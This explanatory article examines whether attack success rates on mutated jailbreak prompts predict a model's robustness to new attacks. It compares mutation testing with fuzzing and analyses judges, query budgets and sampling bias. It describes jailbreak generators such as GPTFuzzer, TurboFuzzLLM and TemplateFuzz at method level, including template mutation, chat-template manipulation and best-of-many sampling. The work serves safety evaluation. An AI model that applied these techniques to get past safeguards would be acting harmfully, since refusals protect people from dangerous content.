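# Do mutated jailbreak prompts measure a model's robustness to new attacks, or only to the mutations tried?

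## What are mutation testing and mutation-based jailbreak generation?

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests' score is the share of copies on which at least one test fails. The method dates from the 1970s.

Mutation-based jailbreak generation is much newer than mutation testing and comes from the study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak prompt is a text written to get the forbidden answer anyway. Generators alter known jailbreak prompts by fixed rules, such as paraphrasing or swapping a word, then send the results to a model and count how many succeed.

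Mutation testing and mutation-based jailbreak generation share a vocabulary, and both report results as a percentage. A model that refuses 95% of several thousand mutated prompts may still not refuse most new attacks. Software engineers have debated for decades whether a similar inference from mutation testing scores is justified, and most of their concepts apply to prompts with some adjustment.

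### Grading tests with artificial faults

A good set of tests, or test suite, finds the real faults in a program. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that this definition isn't useful in practice, because the set of real faults is usually unknowable. Researchers therefore create artificial faults. A *mutation operator* is a fixed rule for altering a program, such as swapping one comparison sign for another. Applying it at one place gives a *mutant*, a copy of the program with one small fault. A copy with two or more such changes is a *higher-order mutant*.

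The University of Washington's *Mutation-based Testing*, a set of course slides, works through a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
public int min(int a, int b) {
    return a < b ? a : b;
}
```

The second line means "if a is less than b, return a; otherwise return b". The slides show four mutants of it, each run on three inputs. The original returns 1 for all three inputs, and a mutant that gives a wrong answer returns 2.

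| Mutant | Input (1, 2) | Input (1, 1) | Input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: always return a | right | right | **wrong** |
| M2: always return b | **wrong** | right | right |
| M3: `<` becomes `>=` | **wrong** | right | **wrong** |
| M4: `<` becomes `<=` | right | right | right |

Suppose the test suite has one test, which calls the function with (2, 1) and expects 1. M3 returns 2, so the test fails, which testers call *killing* the mutant. It also kills M1. M2 survives because it always returns b, which is the right answer for this input. Adding a second test with (1, 2) fixes this weakness. A test with (1, 1) would kill none of the mutants, even though it runs the function's only line of code. Testers therefore don't rely only on code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute.

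M4 is a different case. It departs from the original only when a equals b, and then it returns a where the original returns b, which is the same number. No input can expose the change. M4 is an *equivalent mutant*, one that behaves exactly like the original program, and it would be unfair to mark a test suite down for missing it. (Recognising such mutants is a hard problem in its own right, and mutated prompts have a version of it.)

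Wong (2013), in *Mutation Testing*, defines the *mutation score* as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. With the single test (2, 1), the score for `min` is 2 ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%. With both tests, it is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. Including M4, the equivalent mutant, would lower these scores to 50% and 75%.

The 100% score means that the two tests detect every detectable fault on a list of four. If a programmer compared the absolute values of a and b by mistake, the faulty version would still pass both tests, since it returns 1 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Given (−3, 2), it would wrongly return 2. The tests miss this fault despite their perfect score on the mutants because none of the four operators introduces a mistake about signs and neither test uses a negative number.

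Mutation testers rely on two assumptions to generalize from mutants to real faults. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) state them as axioms of the method in *Mutation Analysis*. The *finite neighbourhood hypothesis* holds that a faulty program is within a limited number of edits of the correct one, since programmers mostly get things nearly right. The *coupling effect* is the hypothesis that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. Both are claims about how programmers and programs behave, so researchers had to check them against real bugs.

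### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A *refusal* is a response in which a model declines a request. *Safeguards* are the measures a developer uses to stop harmful answers, and they are often layered. Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, describes a common arrangement in which a filter first checks the incoming text against a list of suspicious patterns, and any text that passes goes to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. *Defence* here means the model together with its safeguards.

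Many jailbreak prompts have two parts. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) separates the *question*, the harmful thing the attacker wants to know, from the *template*, the surrounding text meant to get the question past the safeguards. One template can carry many questions. A *seed prompt* is an existing prompt that a generator starts from, and a *mutated prompt* is the result of applying one or more operators to it.

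The operators can be quite ordinary. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, which substitute near-synonyms, insert or delete a modifier, change the first person to the third or the reverse, paraphrase the whole request, or replace one social group with another. The researchers applied these operators, singly and in chains, to 97 plainly harmful requests. After filtering, they had 1,836 mutated prompts, all of which they sent to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

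*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how to decide which responses count as successful attacks. An attack is a transformation τ that turns a harmful base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P), and the target system L gives a response R = L(τ(P)). A *judge* J, which may be a person or a program, examines R alongside P and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the fraction of attacks to which the judge gives a 1.

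The ASR depends on whether the tester counts attempts or goals. Suppose a tester tries ten mutated prompts for each of ten harmful goals, and exactly one prompt per goal succeeds. The ASR is 10% if the tester counts attempts and 100% if the tester counts goals. Both conventions are in use, so a percentage means little unless the tester says which one was used. The *block rate* is one minus the ASR under the same convention.

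The choice of judge can matter even more than the unit of counting. Maiorano tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the pattern filter switched off, on 45 adversarial prompts and altered versions of them. Searching the responses for set refusal phrases gave a block rate of 0% in all five threat categories. When a language model judged the responses to one group of the altered prompts, the block rate was between 56% and 100%. Maiorano's explanation is that Gemini worded its refusals too subtly for phrase matching to catch.

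The automated judges that Moshood and colleagues used also made the defence look far worse than a more careful reading did, though for a different reason. They flagged 312 cases in which a model refused a seed prompt and then complied with a mutated version. Three researchers read the flagged cases and confirmed 19. In the rest, they could not confirm both that the mutated prompt still made the harmful request and that the response fulfilled it.

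A *static attack* is fixed before the attacker sees any of the target's responses. An *adaptive attack* changes based on those responses or on what the attacker knows about the defence. Maiorano's altered prompts were static, since all of them existed before the first run against the defence. He treats his block rates as upper bounds because an attacker with live feedback might find openings that a fixed list misses.

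### Two meanings of "mutation"

Mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests fixed. Jailbreak generators instead come from *fuzzing*, which changes the inputs while the program stays the same. *Intro Fuzz Testing*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the simplest form as feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes or hangs. Fuzzing grew out of a class project whose results appeared in 1990. Later tools improved on purely random input by starting from inputs already known to be interesting. These *mutation fuzzers* pick an input from a stock of seeds, change it slightly (by one byte, say), run the program on it, and add the new input to the stock if something noteworthy happens. Gopinath and colleagues, who describe this process, use AFL as their standard example.

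*Fuzz Testing*, course material from the University of British Columbia, warns students not to confuse mutational fuzzing with mutation testing and calls the two unrelated. *How is mutation testing different to fuzzing?*, a manual page from mutants.rs, which documents a mutation testing tool, treats them as complementary: fuzzing finds bugs that strange inputs trigger, while mutation testing measures whether a test suite notices a change in the code. Kim, in *Mutation Testing*, writes that "Mutants are not tests, but used to find good tests". A mutated jailbreak prompt, however, is itself a test, because someone sends it to the model to see what happens.

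Yu and colleagues modeled their tool GPTFuzzer on the fuzzer AFL. It starts with jailbreak templates written by people, mutates them, and keeps those that succeed as seeds for the next round. This is fuzzing, yet the researchers call the altered templates "mutants" and list "more comprehensive robustness evaluations" among the advantages of automation. A fuzzer produces a list of failures, but an evaluation of robustness is a claim about the failures that remain, which needs further argument.

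Mutation testing and mutation-based jailbreak generation are easy to confuse because they produce similar-looking numbers. *WalledEval* (2024), a safety testing toolkit, applies nine mutations to 200 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark, which makes 1,800 test items, and reports the percentage of safe responses for each model. This has the same form as a mutation score, which is the number of items caught divided by the number made. Moshood and colleagues even call their own method "mutation testing", though they mutate the prompts. When they found no failure that contradicted a developer's published safety claim, they recorded "no counterexample observed" and declined to call the claim verified.

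### Reading a block rate as a mutation score

If a block rate is to work like a mutation score, each part of the software procedure needs a counterpart. The natural correspondence is this:

| Mutation testing | Mutated jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|
| Test suite | The defence |
| Original program, which the tests should pass | Harmless request, which the defence should let through |
| Mutant | Mutated prompt |
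| Kill | Refusal |
| Surviving mutant | Successful jailbreak |
| Mutation score | Block rate |
| Real fault | Prompt from a new attacker |

A *new attacker* is someone whose methods are not among those that the operators and seeds of the test can produce.

The defence can be treated as a test suite because both are detectors, and other researchers have graded detectors this way. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) tested language models that review class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a software design and how they relate. The experimenters planted 547 known defects in the diagrams and checked whether six configurations of the reviewing model reported them. The overall kill ratio was 82.4%.

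The correspondence is loose in places. In that study, a kill required the reviewer to report an issue matching the planted defect. A refusal needs no matching reason, so a defence gets the same credit for rejecting a prompt over one odd word as for recognising the request behind it. "Refusal" in the table is also shorthand, since most judges count a rambling, unhelpful answer as a block too. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies treat safety and refusal as the same thing. The row about harmless requests matters because a model that refused every request would have a block rate of 100%, whereas a software test has to pass on the original program before its failure on a mutant means anything.

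A deeper difference is that program mutants start from the correct program and vary it in every way the operators allow, whereas mutated prompts start from attacks that have already happened. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) advise against the equivalent practice in software, which is to model mutants on bugs that programmers have already fixed. They argue that this biases the evaluation towards past problems and gives less weight to finding unknown ones. Jailbreak generators have this bias built in. The finite neighbourhood hypothesis also has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks, because a new attack need not be within a few edits of an old one.

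A second analogy is closer to what fuzzing does. It treats the set of prompts as the test suite and the model as the program under test. A successful jailbreak is then a failing test that has exposed a fault, and a high block rate means only that the program passed most of its tests, either because it is sound or because the tests are weak. To find out which, a tester would have to grade the prompts. Mutation testing grades a test suite by planting faults in the program and checking whether the tests detect them.

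Görz and colleagues tested several well-known fuzzers on seven programs in which they had planted 141,278 faults. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those it reached, or 8.8% of the total. Some of the faults it missed were equivalent mutants, which nothing could detect, so its detection rate for detectable faults is somewhat higher. Even so, if the best fuzzer in the study finds no faults in a program, that is weak evidence that the program has none.

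*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. It tests systems of several cooperating models that share tools under access rules. Its fourteen operators damage the system, for instance by cutting the link through which one model hands a customer to another, or by lifting a ban on using a certain tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 mutants of ten systems and ran four test suites on them, including a reference suite built to exercise every link and rule. The best of the three ordinary suites scored 0.717 when a kill meant any visible change in coordination, and 0.559 when it meant a forbidden tool call. The ordinary suites caught the removal of a restriction only 19% to 28% of the time. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that earlier mutation work on language models altered prompts rather than the system. To grade a set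 of jailbreak prompts by their method, one would make copies of a model with deliberately weakened safeguards and count how many the prompts revealed as weakened.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) makes the same distinction for automatic checkers in general, between altering what a checker examines and altering the checker. A block rate on mutated prompts comes from altering the inputs, so it measures how one defence handled a particular family of them.

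Let G be the set of prompts that a given collection of operators can make from a given collection of seeds. An operator that uses a language model to paraphrase could in principle produce almost any text, so G should include only prompts that the operators produce with some regularity. *Operator coverage* is how much of G a test has tried. Even when coverage is low, the block rate on the prompts tried may still be a fair guide to the rest of G, provided the tester drew them at random. But a new attacker's prompts lie outside G, so sampling more of G does not test them. The question is therefore when a high block rate on prompts in G supports a claim about the block rate on prompts outside it.

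Two defences could each block 98% of the mutated prompts in a test for different reasons. One recognises a phrase that the seeds share and the mutation operators rarely change, while the other identifies what the prompt is asking for, however the request is presented. The first will probably fail against an attacker who has never seen the seeds, but the second has a fair chance of holding. Because their block rates are identical, predicting how either would perform against that attacker requires further evidence about why it refused the prompts and how the attacker's methods relate to the operators.

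## How do tools generate mutated jailbreak prompts?

Most generators of mutated jailbreak prompts follow the same loop as GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. They pick a jailbreak template from a pool, alter it, and try it on the target model with a harmful question. If the altered template succeeds, they add it to the pool.

### GPTFuzzer's loop

The pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues kept only templates into which any question could be inserted, and they rewrote those that needed several turns of conversation to work in one message. They took 100 harmful questions from two public datasets.

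Each round begins with the choice of a template. Picking at random treats all templates alike, although some work far better than others. A common alternative in software fuzzing is to give each template a score and pick the highest:

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the tool has picked this template, and c is a constant. The r̄ term raises the score of templates that have succeeded before, and the square root raises the score of templates the tool has rarely tried.

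Yu and colleagues found that this rule kept selecting descendants of a few templates. Their own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a tree, with each mutated template below its parent. The tool moves down the tree, taking the best-scoring branch at each fork. To spread out the choices, it sometimes stops early, which gives older templates another turn, and it gives a success less reward the deeper it is in the tree.

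The tool then picks one of five operators at random and has ChatGPT apply it. Depending on the operator, ChatGPT writes a new template in the same style, merges two templates, adds text at the beginning, condenses the template, or rewords it. Because ChatGPT's output varies between calls, the same operator can turn one template into many different ones.

Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 responses by hand to train the judge, a small language model. The judge agreed with the human label on 96% of the responses held back for checking, compared with 71% for a search for stock refusal phrases. A response counts as a success if it contains the forbidden content, even when warnings surround it. When the tool tests a template on many questions at once, it adds the template to the pool if even one response succeeds.

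In one experiment, Yu and colleagues let the tool send 50,000 queries to Llama-2-7B-Chat, enough to test 500 new templates on all 100 questions. This open model from Meta had resisted the original templates better than the two other models they tried. The best original template had worked on 20 questions, and the best five together on 47. After the run, the best template worked on 60 questions, and the best five together on 87.

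### What it kept from AFL, and what its authors concluded

GPTFuzzer follows AFL's cycle of mutating seeds and saving some of the results, but it could not use AFL's method of choosing which to save. AFL tracks which parts of a program's code each input runs, and it saves inputs that reach new code even if nothing crashes. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM-Fuzzer*, a later version of the tool, that they had neither code coverage nor crashes to guide them. Their only signal was whether the response was harmful.

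AFL therefore keeps inputs that trigger new behavior as well as those that crash the program, whereas GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that produce a jailbreak. It discards a template that draws an unfamiliar kind of refusal, even though one more change might turn it into a new kind of jailbreak. It also has no measure like code coverage to show how much a run has left untried.

Yu and colleagues give good evidence that models remain vulnerable to variations of templates they have learned to refuse. After a ChatGPT update blocked a known template, for example, adding text at the beginning made it work again. In the 2024 version of their paper, they chose 100 questions on which all 77 original templates had failed against both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. With up to 500 queries per question, the tool succeeded on an average of about 97 questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 for Llama-2. The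 failure of the original templates therefore did not show that the models were robust on these questions.

They also argued that an automated tool explores a broader range of weaknesses than people can, and they recommended theirs for "rigorous evaluations of LLM robustness". But they acknowledged that the new templates often share expressions or structures and that finding new attack patterns remains very difficult, which gives a reason to doubt this larger claim.

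### Later tools

*TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loop and more than doubles the number of operators. It adds one that discourages refusals, one that steers the opening of the answer, one that adds text at the end, and two that show a language model earlier successes and have it imitate them. A sixth leaves the template unchanged, so the tool can return to questions it skipped. The tool also learns which operators to use by scoring each one separately for the descendants of each original template. The latest result makes up about 40% of the updated score. If a template fails on about the first tenth of the questions, the tool abandons it.

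In February 2025, Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared their tool, TurboFuzzLLM, with GPTFuzzer on 200 questions from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each tool had 4,000 queries and used the same judge and the same model to rewrite prompts. Against GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 28%. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 100% and 58%.

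*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates a different part of the input, the chat template. This is the fixed formatting that software adds to a conversation before the model receives it, to mark who is speaking and where each message ends. It is unrelated to jailbreak templates. TemplateFuzz starts from the model's default template and has five operators, which change the standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the speaker labels, the boundary marks, or the cue for the model to begin its answer. The tool favours operators that have produced jailbreaks without damaging the model's answers to ordinary exam questions, and gives a bonus to those it has used less.

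In April 2026, Shen and colleagues reported that the five best chat templates together succeeded on an average of 98.2% of 520 questions across twelve open models. This attack requires control over the formatting, which someone typing into a commercial chatbot lacks. So for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other commercial models, the researchers put the altered formatting inside the message itself. The five best versions succeeded on 80% to 100% of 100 questions.

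*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses a similar search to find ordinary mistakes, such as breaking an instruction or misusing a tool, rather than harmful answers. Its five operators reword the task, add a misleading detail, change the persona, add conflicting requirements, or wrap the task in a jailbreak-style template. In June 2026, Khandelwal reported that all 45 seeds led to a failure in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model chosen for its weakness. A 100% failure rate can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, so Khandelwal also counted how many rounds each failure took. Instruction-following tasks took an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with 1.1 for reasoning and tool use.

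LEST, which Moshood and colleagues described in October 2026, makes all its prompts before the target model receives any. Its seed prompts have no jailbreak template around them. LEST picks a random prompt from the pool and applies a random operator from those that fit it. It adds the result to the pool if it passes automatic checks on wording and meaning, whether or not it would work as an attack. Of the 19 failures that human readers confirmed, 8 came from Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 from GPT-5.5.

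| Tool | Seeds | Operators | Selection | Budget | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | 77 jailbreak templates | 5 | Templates by past success, operators at random | 50,000 queries for 100 questions | Small model trained on hand-labelled responses |
| TurboFuzzLLM (February 2025) | Existing jailbreak templates | 11 | Learned scores for templates and operators | 4,000 queries for 200 questions | Language model trained for HarmBench |
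| TemplateFuzz (April 2026) | The model's default chat template | 5 | Both by past success, with a bonus for rarely used operators | 100 rounds of 520 questions on open models | Keyword rules, 88% accurate |
| AdversaBench (June 2026) | 45 ordinary tasks | 5 | Best operator so far, 80% of the time | 5 rounds per seed | Three language models, with a fourth for split votes |
| LEST (October 2026) | 97 harmful requests | 7 | Both at random | Five runs of 20 minutes | Three language models, then human readers |

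The results of these tools can't be compared directly. TemplateFuzz's 98.2% and LEST's 19 confirmed failures come from different models, kinds of mutation and standards of proof, and only one of the two tools searched for mutations that worked.

### Which prompts a tool can reach

The seeds and operators determine the set of prompts that a tool can make, which the previous section called G. GPTFuzzer changes the template but leaves the question unchanged. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a defence could therefore reject its prompts by matching keywords in the question. Such a defence might block every prompt in the test and still fail if someone reworded the question. LEST rewords the request and adds no template, so a defence could do well on one tool's prompts and badly on the other's.

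Adding operators doesn't necessarily make G much broader. When Yu and colleagues removed one operator at a time from the 2024 version, the success rate of the best template against Llama-2 fell from 58% to between 51% and 56%, so the effects of the five operators evidently overlap a lot. Goel and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they removed their new operators from TurboFuzzLLM. Its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 98% to 54%. The new operators apparently produced prompts that the older kinds would have found slowly or not at all.

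The choice of seed templates also matters, especially when queries are limited. Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer on 46 questions that Llama-2 had refused under all the original templates, using the same mutation operators with different seeds and allowing up to 500 queries per question. The tool succeeded on all 46 questions when it started from the five best templates, with an average of 22 queries. It succeeded on only 21 when it started from templates that had never worked on Llama-2, and the average rose to 359 queries.

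The selection rule and the budget then determine how much of G a run explores. Goel and colleagues changed the settings one at a time while keeping GPT-4o as the target and using the same questions and judge:

| Generator | Questions on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM, complete | 98% |
| Without the learned selection rules | 76% |
| Without abandoning weak templates early | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
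| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries instead of 4,000 | 69% |

These results correspond to block rates of 2% to 72% for a single model, and the differences come entirely from the generator. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only with GPTFuzzer, on the smaller budget, would have reported that it withstood attacks on nearly three quarters of the questions.

Even the ranking of the tools depends on how the experimenter allocates queries. Shen and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM on their twelve open models, giving each tool 100 templates and testing every template on all 520 questions. The five best templates from GPTFuzzer succeeded on an average of about 89% of questions, and those from TurboFuzzLLM on 84%. When the researchers attacked 50 questions one by one on Llama-2, with at most 50 queries each, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 20 and GPTFuzzer on 8. This is probably because TurboFuzzLLM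 gains most from abandoning weak templates early, which saves no queries when every template is tested on every question.

### How often each kind of prompt appears

Feedback makes a generator more successful by concentrating its attempts on templates that have worked. In the 2024 version of GPTFuzzer, choosing templates at random instead reduced the best template's success rate against Llama-2 from 58% to 34%. This is a strong reason to use feedback when looking for jailbreaks, but it also means that the prompts used to test a model are no longer an even sample of what the mutation operators can produce.

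In 80% of rounds, AdversaBench reuses the operator that has done best so far on that type of task. In the other 20%, it picks at random among all five. If one operator takes the lead early and keeps it, it runs in 84% of rounds and each of the others runs in 4%. If one of those others would succeed one time in ten, there is a 67% chance that it never succeeds over 100 rounds of testing. The tester might then conclude that the model resists this kind of change, even though the tool tried it only about four times.

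Khandelwal's counts are consistent with this. The tool added a misleading detail 16 times and succeeded 9 times. It reworded the prompt only 4 times and used the jailbreak-style wrapper only twice, but succeeded every time. (The full counts appear to cover a pilot with 30 seeds, since they add up to 46 attempts, and 45 seeds would have needed about 69.) Those perfect scores may be luck, but the tool tried the two mutations too few times to tell.

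One early success can also account for a large part of a run, because once a template succeeds, its descendants enter the seed pool and can be selected for further attempts. MCTS-Explore reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, since it is still more likely to select branches that have worked.

In a tool with feedback, the judge also influences which prompts appear. If the judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, the tool rewards the template that produced it and generates more templates like it. Shen and colleagues found that TemplateFuzz's keyword rules wrongly counted 8% of unsuccessful responses as successes. In LEST, by contrast, a judging error distorts the count of failures but doesn't affect which prompts the models receive.

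Random selection does not guarantee an even mix of operators either. Claude Opus 4.8 received 1,798 of LEST's mutated prompts whose seeds it had refused. Paraphrasing was the last operator applied in 32% of them, and synonym substitution in 27%. The two operators that switch between first and third person came last in 23 prompts, or 1.3%. They apply to fewer prompts because they need a suitable subject or pronoun.

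Moshood and colleagues also thinned the prompts after generation, which changed the mix again. They considered prompts with longer chains of mutations first and kept only those that differed enough in wording from the seed and from each other. A loose threshold would have kept 11,081 prompts from all 97 seeds. The threshold they chose kept 1,849 from 87 seeds, and a final filter then removed 13 more prompts. Ten of the original requests therefore had no mutated version in the test, even though the tool had chosen among them at random.

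### Adaptive search with fixed operators

GPTFuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM, TemplateFuzz and AdversaBench are adaptive attacks because the target's responses affect which prompts they send next. LEST is static. The adaptive tools adjust only their search, by learning which of their operators and seeds work on a given model. None of them can create a new operator when the existing ones keep failing.

TurboFuzzLLM comes closest, with two operators that imitate earlier successes, so their output changes as the run goes on. One of them copies a whole chain of successful changes from one template to another, and removing it lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 98% to 61%. But both operators imitate examples from the same run, so they mostly spread and recombine what the tool has already found.

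When Yu and colleagues chose seeds for GPTFuzzer, they left out jailbreaks that split the harmful question into separate pieces. They thought these might work on some models but excluded them because someone has to divide each question by hand. GPTFuzzer's mutation operators must keep a single slot for the whole question, so it cannot produce such a prompt however many queries it is allowed. A person who saw the ordinary templates failing could switch to that method immediately.

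## What quantity does an attack success rate on mutated prompts estimate?

Testers calculate an attack success rate (ASR) from the prompts they sent, but most readers want to know how often other prompts would succeed, such as those the same tool would make in another run or those that attackers will write. Statisticians call this wider rate the *estimand* and the rate from the sample the *estimate*. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare ASRs without working out what the estimands are.

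They compare this to a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe only the people in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to assume that future patients will resemble them and that three-year survival is the right thing to measure.

### Defining the estimand

For jailbreaks, the estimand is the *attack success probability*, α, which is defined for a *threat model* with three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions cover the rest, including what the attacker knows, which method they use and how many tries they get. α is the probability that an attack under these conditions, on a goal drawn from that distribution, gets a response that meets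 the criterion.

A tester can't observe α directly. The judge stands in for the ideal success criterion, and a finite list of requests stands in for the goal distribution.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack it, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. A poor judge undermines validity, as does a list of "harmful" requests that includes harmless ones.

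An attack success rate on mutated prompts estimates a probability that depends partly on the generator used. GPTFuzzer's 28% and TurboFuzzLLM's 98% against GPT-4o therefore estimate two different probabilities, and neither measures GPT-4o's overall vulnerability.

### One try or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for theirs and 31% for the other. The established method got one response per goal. Huang and colleagues' method collected eight responses under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. A separate scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 responses, and the judge assessed that one.

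If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For a goal with a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The same model could therefore score 1% or 98% on the same goal, depending on how many tries count as one attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance, and 49 tries are enough for many requests with a small chance to succeed at least once.

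An average one-try ASR can't predict the result of repeated tries because it doesn't show how failures are spread across goals. One model might always fail on 20% of goals and never on the rest, while another fails 20% of the time on every goal. Both have a one-try ASR of 20%. With 49 tries per goal, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

Most generators try many mutated prompts per goal, so some of their success may come from the number of tries rather than the mutations. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sending 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. The earlier study had reported a one-try ASR of 31%. When they drew 50 responses to each request with highly random sampling, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, though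 with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new jailbreak show that it beats simply repeating the original request. For a mutation tool, that would mean giving the unaltered seed as many tries as the mutated prompts.

A tester can also count a prompt as successful only if it works on more than one attempt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that this can lower an attack's ASR by up to 30 percentage points. A prompt that works half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, but only a 25% chance of succeeding both times.

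Which rate to use depends on the attacker. For someone who needs a single answer and can retry freely, the relevant rate is the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds. The one-try rate is more relevant if the provider closes an account after the first suspicious request. LEST's results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much the two rates can differ. Human readers confirmed 8 failures among 1,798 mutated prompts, or 0.44%. If every prompt carried that same risk for every goal, an attacker who tried 200 such prompts on one goal would have a 59% chance of success. But if the failures all came from a few vulnerable goals, most attackers would still fail after 200 tries.

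### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of mistake, and their effects on the ASR don't generally cancel out. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of other responses that it wrongly counts. With one try per goal, the expected result is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on each system, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The error rates below follow from their figures.

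| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge is more likely to label a given response harmful when it comes from System B. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, wouldn't reveal the problem.

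The choice of judge can change which real model looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, Haiku's ASR was 64% and Sonnet's was 36%. Judges' error rates can also vary with the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks which add strings of nonsense may confuse the target into giving rambling answers that judges mistake for compliance. A mutation operator that garbles its prompts could look effective for the same reason.

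False positives matter most when real failures are rare. Shen and colleagues' keyword rules for TemplateFuzz wrongly counted 8% of unsuccessful responses as successes. A judge with that error rate would give an ASR of about 9% for a model that really fails on 1% of prompts, even if the judge caught every real failure.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true probability:

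α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both systems in the table. But the tester needs error rates for that model and that kind of prompt, so people have to label a sample of the responses.

### The generator's mix of prompts

Even with a perfect judge and an agreed number of tries, the attack success rate depends on how often the generator makes each kind of prompt. Suppose jailbreak prompts fall into families, where each family makes up a fraction w of all prompts and the model fails on a fraction f of the prompts in that family. The overall rate is the sum of w × f over the families.

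Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in family A, 5% in family B and 60% in family C. A mutation tool produces mostly prompts from A, some from B and none from C, while attackers use all three.

| Family | Model's failure rate | Share of the tool's prompts | Share of attackers' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| **Overall ASR** | | **1.4%** | **25.4%** |

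The tool reports a success rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Attackers succeed 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 25.4% of the time, about 18 times as often. The 1.4% is a good estimate of how the model does against the tool, and running the tool for longer would only make that estimate more precise.

The mismatch can also reverse a comparison between two models. A second model that fails on 3% of A, 5% of B and 5% of C would fail on 3.2% of the tool's prompts, and so appear less safe than the first. But attackers would succeed against it 4.2% of the time, less often than against the first.

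If the tester records the results for each family separately and knows what attackers use, reweighting can correct for the tool's excess of A. It can't supply a failure rate for C. Without any data on C, the tester could say only that attackers succeed between 1.4% of the time, if C never works, and 41.4%, if it always does. (The lower figure matches the tool's ASR by coincidence.)

In practice, testers don't know what mix attackers use, and the mix changes. Attackers who notice that C works will use more of it, and if they all switched to C, their success rate would be 60%. A survey of the jailbreaks in circulation today would help a tester choose weights, but the weights could soon be out of date.

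### A run with no failures

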